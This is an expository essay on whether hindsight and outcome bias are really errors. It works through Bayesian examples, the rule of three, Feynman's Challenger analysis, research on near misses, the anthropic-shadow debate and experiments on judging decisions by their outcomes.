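In practice, people judging a past decision rarely know all the evidence the actor had, and they may not be sure what that evidence supported. Hedden starts from this point in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, which defends hindsight bias, though most psychologists regard it as an error. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of it: distorted memories, beliefs about how likely an event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict. Hedden focuses mainly on the second. He discusses jurors who must estimate how probable a derailment was, given the evidence a railway company had at the time. Jurors who know that a train did derail give higher estimates, and Hedden argues that this is often perfectly rational, for two independent reasons.

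His first argument is that the outcome is evidence about what evidence there was at the time. No briefing can tell jurors everything that an experienced railway employee has seen, so a derailment makes it more likely that there were warning signs the jurors never heard about. This assumes that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, but anyone who denies that will have trouble knowing anything. Hedden allows for exceptions, such as a demon planting misleading evidence, in which case a derailment would be a reason to think that the track had looked safe.

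The argument is sound but incomplete, because an accident may be better evidence that a danger existed than that anyone had noticed it. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the rails were cracked, and a 50% chance that workers would have seen any cracks. Assume for simplicity that the probability of a derailment is 30% on cracked rails, whether or not workers saw the cracks, and 2% on good rails. After a derailment, the probability that the rails were cracked rises from 20% to 79%, but the probability that a worker saw cracks rises only from 10% to 39%. A juror who concluded that the company knew about the danger just because the track was dangerous would be going too far.

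Hedden's second argument applies even to a judge who has all of the actor's evidence, because she may not know what it supports. He imagines an analyst with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of a regression, the statistical calculation that relates them. One way of writing the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst has no idea which is right, and so is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer. If the analyst learns that this person did get it, then by Bayes' rule the analyst should become 99.9% confident that 0.999 was the right answer.

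Hedden claims only that the cancer helps an uncertain person find out whether the data supported the higher figure. The cancer did not change what the data supported, so his argument is compatible with the prospective standard.

He also derives the conclusion from a view that most philosophers writing on the subject accept. If an expert tells you that your evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than you had realised, you should become more confident of the hypothesis. And whenever learning *A* should make you more confident of *B*, learning *B* should make you more confident of *A*. So learning that the hypothesis is true should make you more confident that your evidence supported it strongly.

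Hedden considers the objection that a perfectly rational person would already know what any body of evidence supports, since working that out takes only reasoning. He replies that if this is the only thing wrong with hindsight bias, it is hardly an embarrassing failure, because nobody expects people to be perfect reasoners. He also doubts the objection itself. In an example he takes from David Christensen, a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable logical errors in 99% of people. She is in fact immune, but it would be unreasonable for her to be sure of that, or of her proof.

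### How large the shift should be

Hedden admits that people may shift their estimates too far, or do so for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. A short calculation shows how far is too far. Suppose the judge considers several values *s* for the risk that the evidence supported, and gives each one a probability *q*(*s*). Her average estimate is *m* = Σ *q*(*s*)*s*. If she trusts the evidence, so that she expects events to happen as often as it indicates, then on learning that the event occurred she should change each *q*(*s*) to *q*(*s*)*s*/*m*. Her new average is Σ *q*(*s*)*s*²/*m*. The sum Σ *q*(*s*)*s*² equals *m*² plus the variance *v*, which measures how spread out the possible values are, so

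new average = *m* + *v*/*m*.

For a judge who is torn between two equally likely readings of the evidence, this gives:

| Risk on each reading | Average before the event | Average after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% or 2% | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| 8% or 12% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 10% on both | 10% | 10% |

When the judge has no doubt about what the evidence supported, *v* is zero and the outcome should not change her estimate of the risk, but if she has a little doubt, she should adjust it slightly. A juror who would have put the risk at about 10%, give or take two points, cannot use Hedden's second argument to justify putting it at 40% because the train derailed.

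Small shifts can still matter when they affect whether the risk was probably above or below a threshold. In the original example, with a perfect test, releasing the product was sound only if the risk was below about 0.95%. Suppose an auditor has read the whole file and thinks it equally likely that the evidence supported a risk of 0.5% or 2%. If the product turns out to be flawed, the probability that 2% was the right reading rises from 50% to 80%, so the auditor should now think that the file probably supported testing.

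However, this does not quite show that the managers chose badly. If they had the same difficulty reading the file and could not resolve it, they should have treated the risk as 1.25%. At that risk, releasing was worth about 7.4 and testing 8, so they should have tested, whichever reading was correct. The flaw helps the auditor see which reading was right, but the managers could not have used it. Mason's version of the prospective standard asks what a reasonable agent would have believed. On that version, Hedden's second argument counts against the managers only if they could have found the right reading, perhaps by hiring a statistician.

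### Whether psychologists already allow for this

Hedden accuses researchers on hindsight bias of committing what he calls the "fallacy fallacy", which is thinking that something is a fallacy when it isn't. The philosopher Gerken replies in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them, use them in explanations, and design and interpret studies with them in mind. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both outcome bias and hindsight bias.

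Baron and Hershey's work supports him. In 1988 they explained why outcomes can be fair evidence, and in their outcome-bias experiments they told subjects the probabilities and said that the decision-maker knew nothing else relevant. This also answers Hedden's second argument, because nobody needs to work out what an 8% risk of death amounts to.

Hedden's argument is harder to answer when people read a story and estimate the probability for themselves. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study of this kind, in which Baruch Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to estimate what probability others would have given without knowing it. Both groups had the same facts, so there was no Actor Information to guess at. But someone can know all the facts in a story and still be unsure how strongly they point to one ending, or how other readers would interpret them, so some of the shift in estimates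 could be reasonable.

Psychologists had already disagreed about whether research on judging by outcomes must establish that such judgment is a bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research that failed to do so. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", and that one can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are biased.

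Because careful decisions turn out badly less often than careless ones, a bad outcome makes it *more likely* than before that the decision was careless. This is enough to make outcomes relevant, but it does not necessarily mean that the decision was probably careless. In the industry with strict inspections, the judge puts the probability of carelessness at only 34% after a bad outcome. Concluding that a decision was probably careless because careless decisions tend to turn out badly and this one did is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the mistake of arguing that if it rained the grass is wet, the grass is wet, and so it rained. Lipshitz's second point still seems right, since a psychologist can measure how much people's ratings change without first settling how much they should.

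### Remembering one's own opinion

Similar reasoning applies to people's memories of what they themselves thought. Suppose that a manager never wrote down how risky she considered the product, and now believes that she would have said either 5% or 15%. She also trusts her judgement, at least to the extent of thinking that she worries more about products that turn out to be flawed than about others. When she learns that this one was flawed, she should think it more likely that she had been at 15%. In symbols, if *P*(*e*) is the probability she originally gave to an event *e*, her estimate of that number should go up once she learns that *e* happened:

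E(*P*(*e*) | *e*) > E(*P*(*e*)).

She could avoid this shift only by being completely certain what her earlier opinion was, or by denying that her opinions are positively correlated with the truth. On this argument, a sensible person with an uncertain memory will show some hindsight bias.

One objection is that people who complain about hindsight bias usually have a different case in mind, in which someone revises an earlier estimate after seeing the result. If the manager told a colleague "five per cent", the result doesn't change what she said. Changing the figure to 12% afterwards would make her look like a better forecaster than she was, and she would learn less from her mistake.

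A defender of the argument can say that people often name a figure without being sure it matches their confidence, so "five per cent" might have understated her worry. Critics doubt that any such hidden, more exact opinion exists. If she gave the figure honestly, it was her opinion, and at most she can now say that she should have given a higher one.

The critics are surely right when a record exists, as in most memory experiments, where the researcher wrote down the first answer. Without a record, the argument has some force, but it justifies only a modest shift. If 5% and 15% seemed equally likely and the manager trusts her judgement completely, the formula above moves her estimate from 10% to 12.5%. That is too small a shift to justify remembering that she expected the flaw all along. The argument also applies to good outcomes, so she should remember having worried slightly less about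 the products that turned out to be fine.

### When a very good result is a bad sign

Unlike in the cases so far, a good result can be evidence of a bad decision if the judge knows how good it was as well as whether the product worked. In the original release-or-test example, a firm that tests gets 8 whatever happens, while a firm that releases immediately gets 10 or −200. A judge who sees a payoff of 10 therefore knows that the firm skipped the test. At a 10% risk of losing 200, skipping it was the unsound choice, so the best possible payoff is conclusive evidence of a bad decision. A judge who knew only that the product was safe would have thought slightly better of the firm's decision.

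The payoff is evidence about the decision because it shows what the firm did, but whether that was a mistake still depends on the risk. If the evidence had supported a risk of 0.5%, releasing would have been sound, and a payoff of 10 would have counted in the firm's favour.

Payoffs are seldom so revealing in real life, because other things affect them too. Suppose that market conditions add 2 to the firm's payoff, leave it unchanged, or subtract 2, each with probability one third. At a 10% risk of a flaw, and starting from even odds, the judge should conclude:

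| Payoff | Probability if the firm tested | Probability if it skipped the test | Probability that it skipped the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 30% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 30% | 47.4% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| About −200 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The firms with the highest payoffs skipped the test, as did the firms that ended in disaster. Only the firms with the mediocre payoff of 6 definitely ran it. Paying managers bonuses in proportion to their results would therefore give the largest bonuses only to people who had skipped the test.

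### Bold forecasts

Similarly, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are so rare that people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to striking news predict them more often, so some of them are right.

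Suppose a boom occurs in 50 years out of 1,000, and full order books precede 30 of the 50 booms but also 95 of the 950 ordinary years. When order books are full, the chance of a boom is only 30/125, or 24%. A forecaster who understands this will always predict an ordinary year and will be right 950 times. One who predicts a boom whenever order books are full will be right 885 times. Yet the second forecaster gets credit for predicting 30 booms, while the first never predicts any.

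Denrell and Fang also studied real forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. They used predictions made by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to *That guy who called the big one?*, a press account of the research. The economists who had made successful bold calls were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California jeans manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. In the researchers' laboratory experiments, people with a high tolerance for risk and a nonconformist streak made the wild predictions.

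Three years is a short time to judge forecasts of rare events, and a few economists could change the result substantially. The theoretical point is more secure, but it does not mean a correct bold forecast is always a bad sign. If good forecasters sometimes have strong private evidence of a boom, they will make some of the successful calls too. A judge would need to know how often good and poor forecasters make such calls, and ideally to see the forecasts that failed.

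Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, extends the argument to entrepreneurs, saying that someone who hits it big with one idea has probably had many failures as well. This may well be true, but being wrong most of the time is a worse fault in a forecaster than in an investor. Suppose that an investment gains 10 in a boom and loses 1 otherwise, and that the chance of a boom is 24% when order books are full. Its expected value is then 0.24 × 10 − 0.76 × 1 = 1.64. An investor who buys it every time order books are full will lose money on about three quarters of these bets, even though all of them are sound. A spectacular gain is good evidence that someone took a long shot, but deciding whether that was poor judgement also requires knowing what the long shot cost and who would have borne the loss.

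### Success in unusual circumstances

Extreme success can also be uninformative because it tends to occur in fields where early luck can matter more than ability. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, start from the fact that in some fields success makes further success more likely. A firm that has a lucky year, for example, begins the next one with more money and more customers. *A normative theory of luck* contrasts this with James March's 1991 model, in which the winners of an intense competition are mainly those who took excessive risks. Expected merit levels off above a certain degree of success in March's model, but it can fall in Denrell and Liu's.

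A better result can be weaker evidence of ability. Suppose that half of all firms are able and half are ordinary, and that equal numbers of each sell in two markets. In the steady market, able firms sell 20 units and ordinary firms sell 10. In the other market, early sales attract more buyers. An able firm there has a 12% chance of selling 1,000 units, an ordinary firm has a 10% chance, and the rest sell almost nothing. A firm that sells 20 units is certainly an able one, while a firm that sells 1,000 has only a 55% chance of being able. Someone who wants to hire an able manager and knows only the sales figures should choose the one whose firm sold 20.

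## What a run of good outcomes shows

A single success barely changes the odds that a firm is careful, but a long run of successes with the same kind of decision raises them substantially. With the earlier failure rates of 1% for careful firms and 10% for careless ones, each success multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Starting from even odds, *n* successes in a row bring them to 1.1ⁿ to 1, which first exceeds 10 to 1 at the 25th success.

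Telling careful firms from careless ones takes longer in a safer industry. If careful firms fail 0.1% of the time and careless ones 1%, each success multiplies the odds that a firm is careful by only about 1.009, so it takes 255 successes to move from even odds to 10 to 1. The number needed is roughly 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the difference between the failure rates. A single failure still multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten, which cancels almost all of those 255 successes.

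Careless firms can also have runs of 25 successes. If a careless firm has a 90% chance of succeeding each time, it has a 7% chance of succeeding 25 times in a row (0.9²⁵), so about 72 out of a thousand careless firms will have a perfect record. An author looking for a firm that has never failed could find one in an industry with no careful firms.

### The rule of three

Often a judge has no particular failure rates to compare, and just wants to know how high the rate could be when nothing has gone wrong yet. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of *p* at which that probability is only 5%:

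(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 25 trials without a failure, the rule gives a bound of 12%, while the exact bound is 11.3%.

If the true failure rate were above the 95% upper bound, a run without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. Engineers with good reason to expect one failure in a thousand trials can still expect that rate after only 25 trials without a failure.

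In the original release-or-test example, releasing without a test is sound only if the risk of a flaw is below 2/210, or about 0.95%. Setting the bound, 3/*n*, equal to 2/210 gives *n* = 315, so the firm would need about 315 trouble-free releases before its record alone could bring the bound down to that threshold.

If skipping the test carries a 2% risk of selling a flawed product each time, which is too high for skipping it to be sound, managers who skip it 25 times still have a 60% chance of never selling one. Those who never do may wrongly feel that experience has vindicated them.

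The 95% standard is demanding. A firm that maximises expected value needs only its average estimate of the risk to be below 0.95%. Suppose it starts by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* clean releases, it should put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to the break-even point after 103 releases. A firm with good reasons for initial optimism would need fewer, but much of its confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the clean releases.

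The firm can get this evidence without gambling. A test that finds no flaw provides as much evidence about the flaw rate as a release that goes well, and it costs only 2. 315 such tests cost 630, about what the firm would lose by releasing three flawed products.

A firm's policy can be sound even if its record isn't perfect. *The Safety Illusion* explains that repeating a slightly risky action can make a bad outcome much more likely than people expect. If each release has a 0.5% risk of a flaw, releasing is the sound choice every time by expected value, but the firm has only a 21% chance of getting through 315 releases without a flaw.

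### Trials that are not alike

These formulas assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials are independent. A thousand customers who use a product without trouble may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials, because they all use the same design. If that design fails only in very cold weather, a thousand customers in a mild summer will not discover the fault.

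A safe trial can make the next one more dangerous. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, without spinning the cylinder between pulls, faces a risk of 1/6 on the first pull, 1/5 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The risk of failure also rises with use in machines that wear out, though usually less sharply.

When each release is a new and more powerful product, as with successive AI models, the record of earlier releases may concern a different risk from the one the next release carries. Suppose that the risk of a serious flaw starts at 0.1% and doubles with every release. By the fifth release it is 1.6%, well above the break-even point, yet the firm has a 97% chance of getting through all five without trouble. It has a 77% chance of getting through eight, and the ninth then carries a risk of about 26%. The earlier releases are still some evidence about the firm's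 habits, but relying on them requires an explanation of why whatever made the old products safe should also protect the new one.

### The Challenger record

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

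Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk per flight was still about 12%, so the record could not establish management's figure of 1 in 100,000. It also barely favoured that figure over the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The probability of 24 safe flights was almost 100% under management's figure and 79% under the engineers', a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

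Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, whereas for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

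On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, or had blown past them. After one flight, the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the bridge's expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge still stands. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could be confident that it would not be three times as deep on the next one.

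An organisation can also lengthen its run of successes by changing what counts as a failure. US aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Inspectors found cracks in many blades of the Shuttle's main engines, but under the definition later used to argue for certifying the engines, only a completely fractured blade was a failure, so no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that regular inspections might have made the cracks a maintenance problem. However, only three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades, which was little evidence that cracks always grow slowly.

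When Feynman estimated the risk of failure in the space shuttle's main engines, he allowed for repairs made after earlier failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but 13 of those failures came in the first half, and engineers had probably fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

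In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of deviations such as seal damage the normalisation of deviance. On her account, when a shuttle crew returned safely despite damaged seals, the people responsible revised their idea of acceptable damage and used the revised standard in later decisions. She held that managers did not knowingly break the rules.

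### How people interpret near misses

The eroded seals were near misses, events that did no harm but would have if chance had gone slightly differently. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. Since only chance separates a near miss from a failure, the gap between those two ratings is hard to defend.

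In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data about failures, but gave only some of them a further paragraph about near misses. Across this second set of studies, people with near-miss information were more inclined to choose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the *probability* of failure. This makes their choices harder to justify, because they seem to have taken more risk without reasoning, well or badly, from the near misses to the conclusion that the system was robust.

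Near misses do not always make people complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig to study when near misses lead people to act instead. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that interpretation matters. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. People who see a near miss as a disaster they avoided are less likely to take precautions next time than people who see it as one that almost happened. People also differ in which interpretation they tend to favour, according to *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which used responses from 298 people to develop a scale for this tendency.

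Hypothetical scenarios may exaggerate the effect on real behaviour. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in these people's decisions about whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year.

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if someone recognises it as one. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study of NASA which found that people recognise more near misses when leaders emphasise safety and the project's importance. Reported near misses may therefore rise because people have become more vigilant, even if the system is no more dangerous.

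### When a near miss should change the estimate

A disaster usually happens when trouble starts and then gets past whatever could have stopped it. If trouble starts with probability *a*, and then causes a disaster with probability *b*, the risk is *ab*. A near miss is a reason to raise *a*, because trouble started, and to lower *b*, because the trouble didn't cause a disaster.

Suppose engineers think it equally likely that seals erode on 1% or 10% of flights, an average of 5.5%. They also think it equally likely that erosion destroys the vehicle 10% or 50% of the time, an average of 30%. Their initial estimate of the risk is 0.055 × 0.30 = 1.65%. Then a seal erodes and the vehicle returns safely. By Bayes' rule, the average for *a* should rise to 9.2%, and the average for *b* should fall to 24.3%. Their new estimate is 2.2%, so the near miss should worry them. The result would be different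 if they had already known one of the two probabilities:

| What the engineers are unsure about | Risk before the near miss | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| How often seals erode and how often erosion is fatal | 1.65% | 2.2% |
| Only how often seals erode | 1.65% | 2.8% |
| Only how often erosion is fatal | 1.65% | 1.3% |

A near miss should therefore raise the estimated risk most when it reveals trouble that people had thought rare. It should lower the estimated risk when everyone already knew the trouble was common but didn't know whether the defences would hold. For example, a hospital that often loses power can be somewhat reassured if its new generator starts as designed, but not if the generator fails and the power happens to return a minute later.

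Even when a run of good outcomes justifies some reassurance, it may not rule out a large risk. If seals have eroded ten times without a disaster, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance that the next erosion is fatal is still 26%.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Unlike the disasters considered so far, one that killed everyone would leave nobody to find it in the record. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains an earlier version of their model.

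In the model, a catastrophe such as an eruption happens with probability *P*, and life survives it with probability *Q*. If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, about 500 of every 1,000 planets have an eruption, and life survives on about 50 of those. Life also continues on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. If life never survived an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however great the risk had been.

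Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If eruptions are frequent and usually fatal, it is very unlikely that anyone will survive for long, even though any survivors will find fewer past eruptions than the real rate would suggest.

A larger example shows how these effects combine. Take a million risky planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and a million quiet ones, where it is 1 in 11. Life survives one eruption in ten on both. After 22 periods, the inhabitants of some planets find exactly two eruptions in their past, a frequency of 1 in 11:

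| | Risky planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited after 22 periods | About 2 | About 153,000 |
| Share of those with exactly two past eruptions | 28% | 1.9% |
| Expected number of such planets | 0.55 | About 2,840 |

Among planets where life survives, a history of two eruptions is about 15 times as common on risky planets as on quiet ones, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. But life survives on so few risky planets that the complete record still favours quiet planets by about 5,000 to 1. The chance of surviving an eruption does not affect this comparison, because life is equally likely to survive two eruptions on either kind of planet. Thomas concludes that, given a long enough record, people should expect the true rate to be close to the observed rate.

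Thomas thinks our survival can be evidence that a risk was low, even though survivors were bound to find that they had survived. He compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, their long lives show little, because he would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he randomly picks ten young people who follow it and they all reach 100, that is strong evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks we need not resemble the centenarians. He imagines Jill, a Martian who knows Earth's whole history and would exist whatever happened there. She could have found Earth lifeless, so its survival is evidence for her that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions. He also knows that he is Jack, but that seems irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt, so Earth's survival seems to be evidence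 for him too.

This reply is persuasive but depends on a disputed assumption. In the table, risky and quiet planets exist side by side. Suppose instead that all planets are of one kind, nobody knows which, and there are so many that some will have inhabitants either way. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is then evidence for the kind with more survivors. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on choices of this sort. He prefers to keep the usual practice of matching one's confidence to known chances, because otherwise even reasoning about a coin could depend on how many people would exist if it landed heads.

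In at least one case, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference to the result. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often some cosmic event sterilises a typical neighbourhood of the universe. They thought that Earth's survival alone could not rule out an average interval as short as a thousand years, so they used planet formation dates. At 95% confidence, they found an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts survival as evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion, which is what the rule of three gives for 13.7 billion years without such an event.

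In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the anthropic shadow but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years. He is more worried that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it. If so, a long record of survival without human interference would be a poor guide to how much interference is safe.

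Even if survival counts fully as evidence, a short record can't rule out a high risk. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years without a war that killed everyone. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of such a war is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 2% chance of surviving another century.

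## How people judge decisions once they know the result

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision, so psychologists who study outcome bias need cases in which it should make no difference. They tell participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and vary the outcome. If participants' ratings of the decision still depend on the outcome, they are giving it too much weight.

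### The heart operation

Baron and Hershey ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

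The operation looks like a good bet. A man has a 92% chance of surviving it and can then expect another 15 years, so it offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, against 10 years in pain without it. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher on average.

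Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story revealed. But the ratings also differed, by an average of 0.48, when the patient made the decision himself.

In two of the pairs, one can work out what the rating should have been. A physician chooses between two tests to find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Treatment always cures disease A if the diagnosis is right, but cures disease B only a third of the time. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure is the same either way:

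- Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 1/3 = 59.3%
- Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1/3 = 59.3%

Choosing Test 1 therefore deserved a rating of 0, meaning it was as good as the opposite decision. The students' average ratings were −0.07 and −0.22 when the treatment worked, but −1.30 and −1.35 when it failed. In these cases, at least, the bias was mostly undeserved criticism after failures rather than undeserved praise after successes.

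Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes *should* affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated successes significantly higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

Eight students is a small sample, but a later experiment produced the same pattern in 29 people who all said that outcomes should not count. Their bias was 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, or about 5% of the scale, compared with 12% in the first experiment. Most of them also predicted the physician's future competence, and their predictions were higher after a success, even though they knew that other hospital staff carried out the procedure. A few people whose answers the researchers excluded thought that outcomes should count because luck is a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his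 decisions".

### Gambles and forgone winnings

People may not quite believe a medical story in which nobody could have learned anything more. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to rate choices between simple gambles, which they were to imagine a fair roulette wheel had settled. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn how the gamble came out whichever he chooses. The average ratings, on the scale from −30 to 30, were:

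| | Gamble pays $300 | Gamble pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| He chose the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| He chose the sure $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The gamble has an expected value of $240, but a cautious person could reasonably prefer the $200. Whichever choice seems better, where the wheel lands should not affect its rating. Yet people rated taking the $200 lower if the gamble would have won, though the man received $200 either way. In each row, the rating is higher when he has no payoff regret. Across four choices of this kind, the result of a gamble the man took moved ratings by 9.9 points, and the result of one he declined moved them by 5.0.

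So a cautious decision can look worse without causing any harm. The managers who test their product and find no flaw gave up 2 and gained nothing, and people may judge them more harshly for it.

A further experiment, with 111 people, tested for outcome bias when there was a good reason to judge the other way. It used the earlier game with an ordinary deck and a "mystery" deck, in which a player who starts with the mystery deck should switch after a loss but not after a win. Each subject read that a fellow student, playing for them both, had chosen one deck and then the other. The subject then said how willing they would be to let that student choose again. When the student had started with the mystery deck, 13 of the 29 people who read about two wins became more willing to let the student choose and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and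 12 less. Because of the outcomes, subjects judged the student who wrongly switched after a win more favorably than the one who rightly switched after a loss. No subject saw both versions, so the effect does not depend on comparing them.

### Larger replications

The first experiment was small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, after registering their predictions in advance. Each person saw only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly before rating the decision. The effect size (the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation) was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

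*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the physician's version in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. People who read that the operation had succeeded were told that it kills 8% of patients, while people who read that the man had died were told that it kills 2%. The failed operation had offered more years of life on average (14.7 instead of 13.8), yet people rated the decision to operate lower in that version. About four weeks later, the same people read the same versions again and gave similar answers.

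| Heart operation | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first survey | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
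| Toubia and colleagues, repeat | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The difference in risk makes Toubia and colleagues' result more striking, but it also makes the effect of the outcome harder to measure. If people paid any attention to the risk, that should have narrowed the gap, so 0.78 probably understates the effect of the outcome alone.

The replication differed from the original in one important way. Only 44 of the 705 people Aiyer and colleagues asked said they probably or definitely should not take the outcome into account. Everyone else was neutral or thought outcomes should count. The 44 still showed a bias, with an effect size of 0.64 (uncertainty range 0.21 to 1.08).

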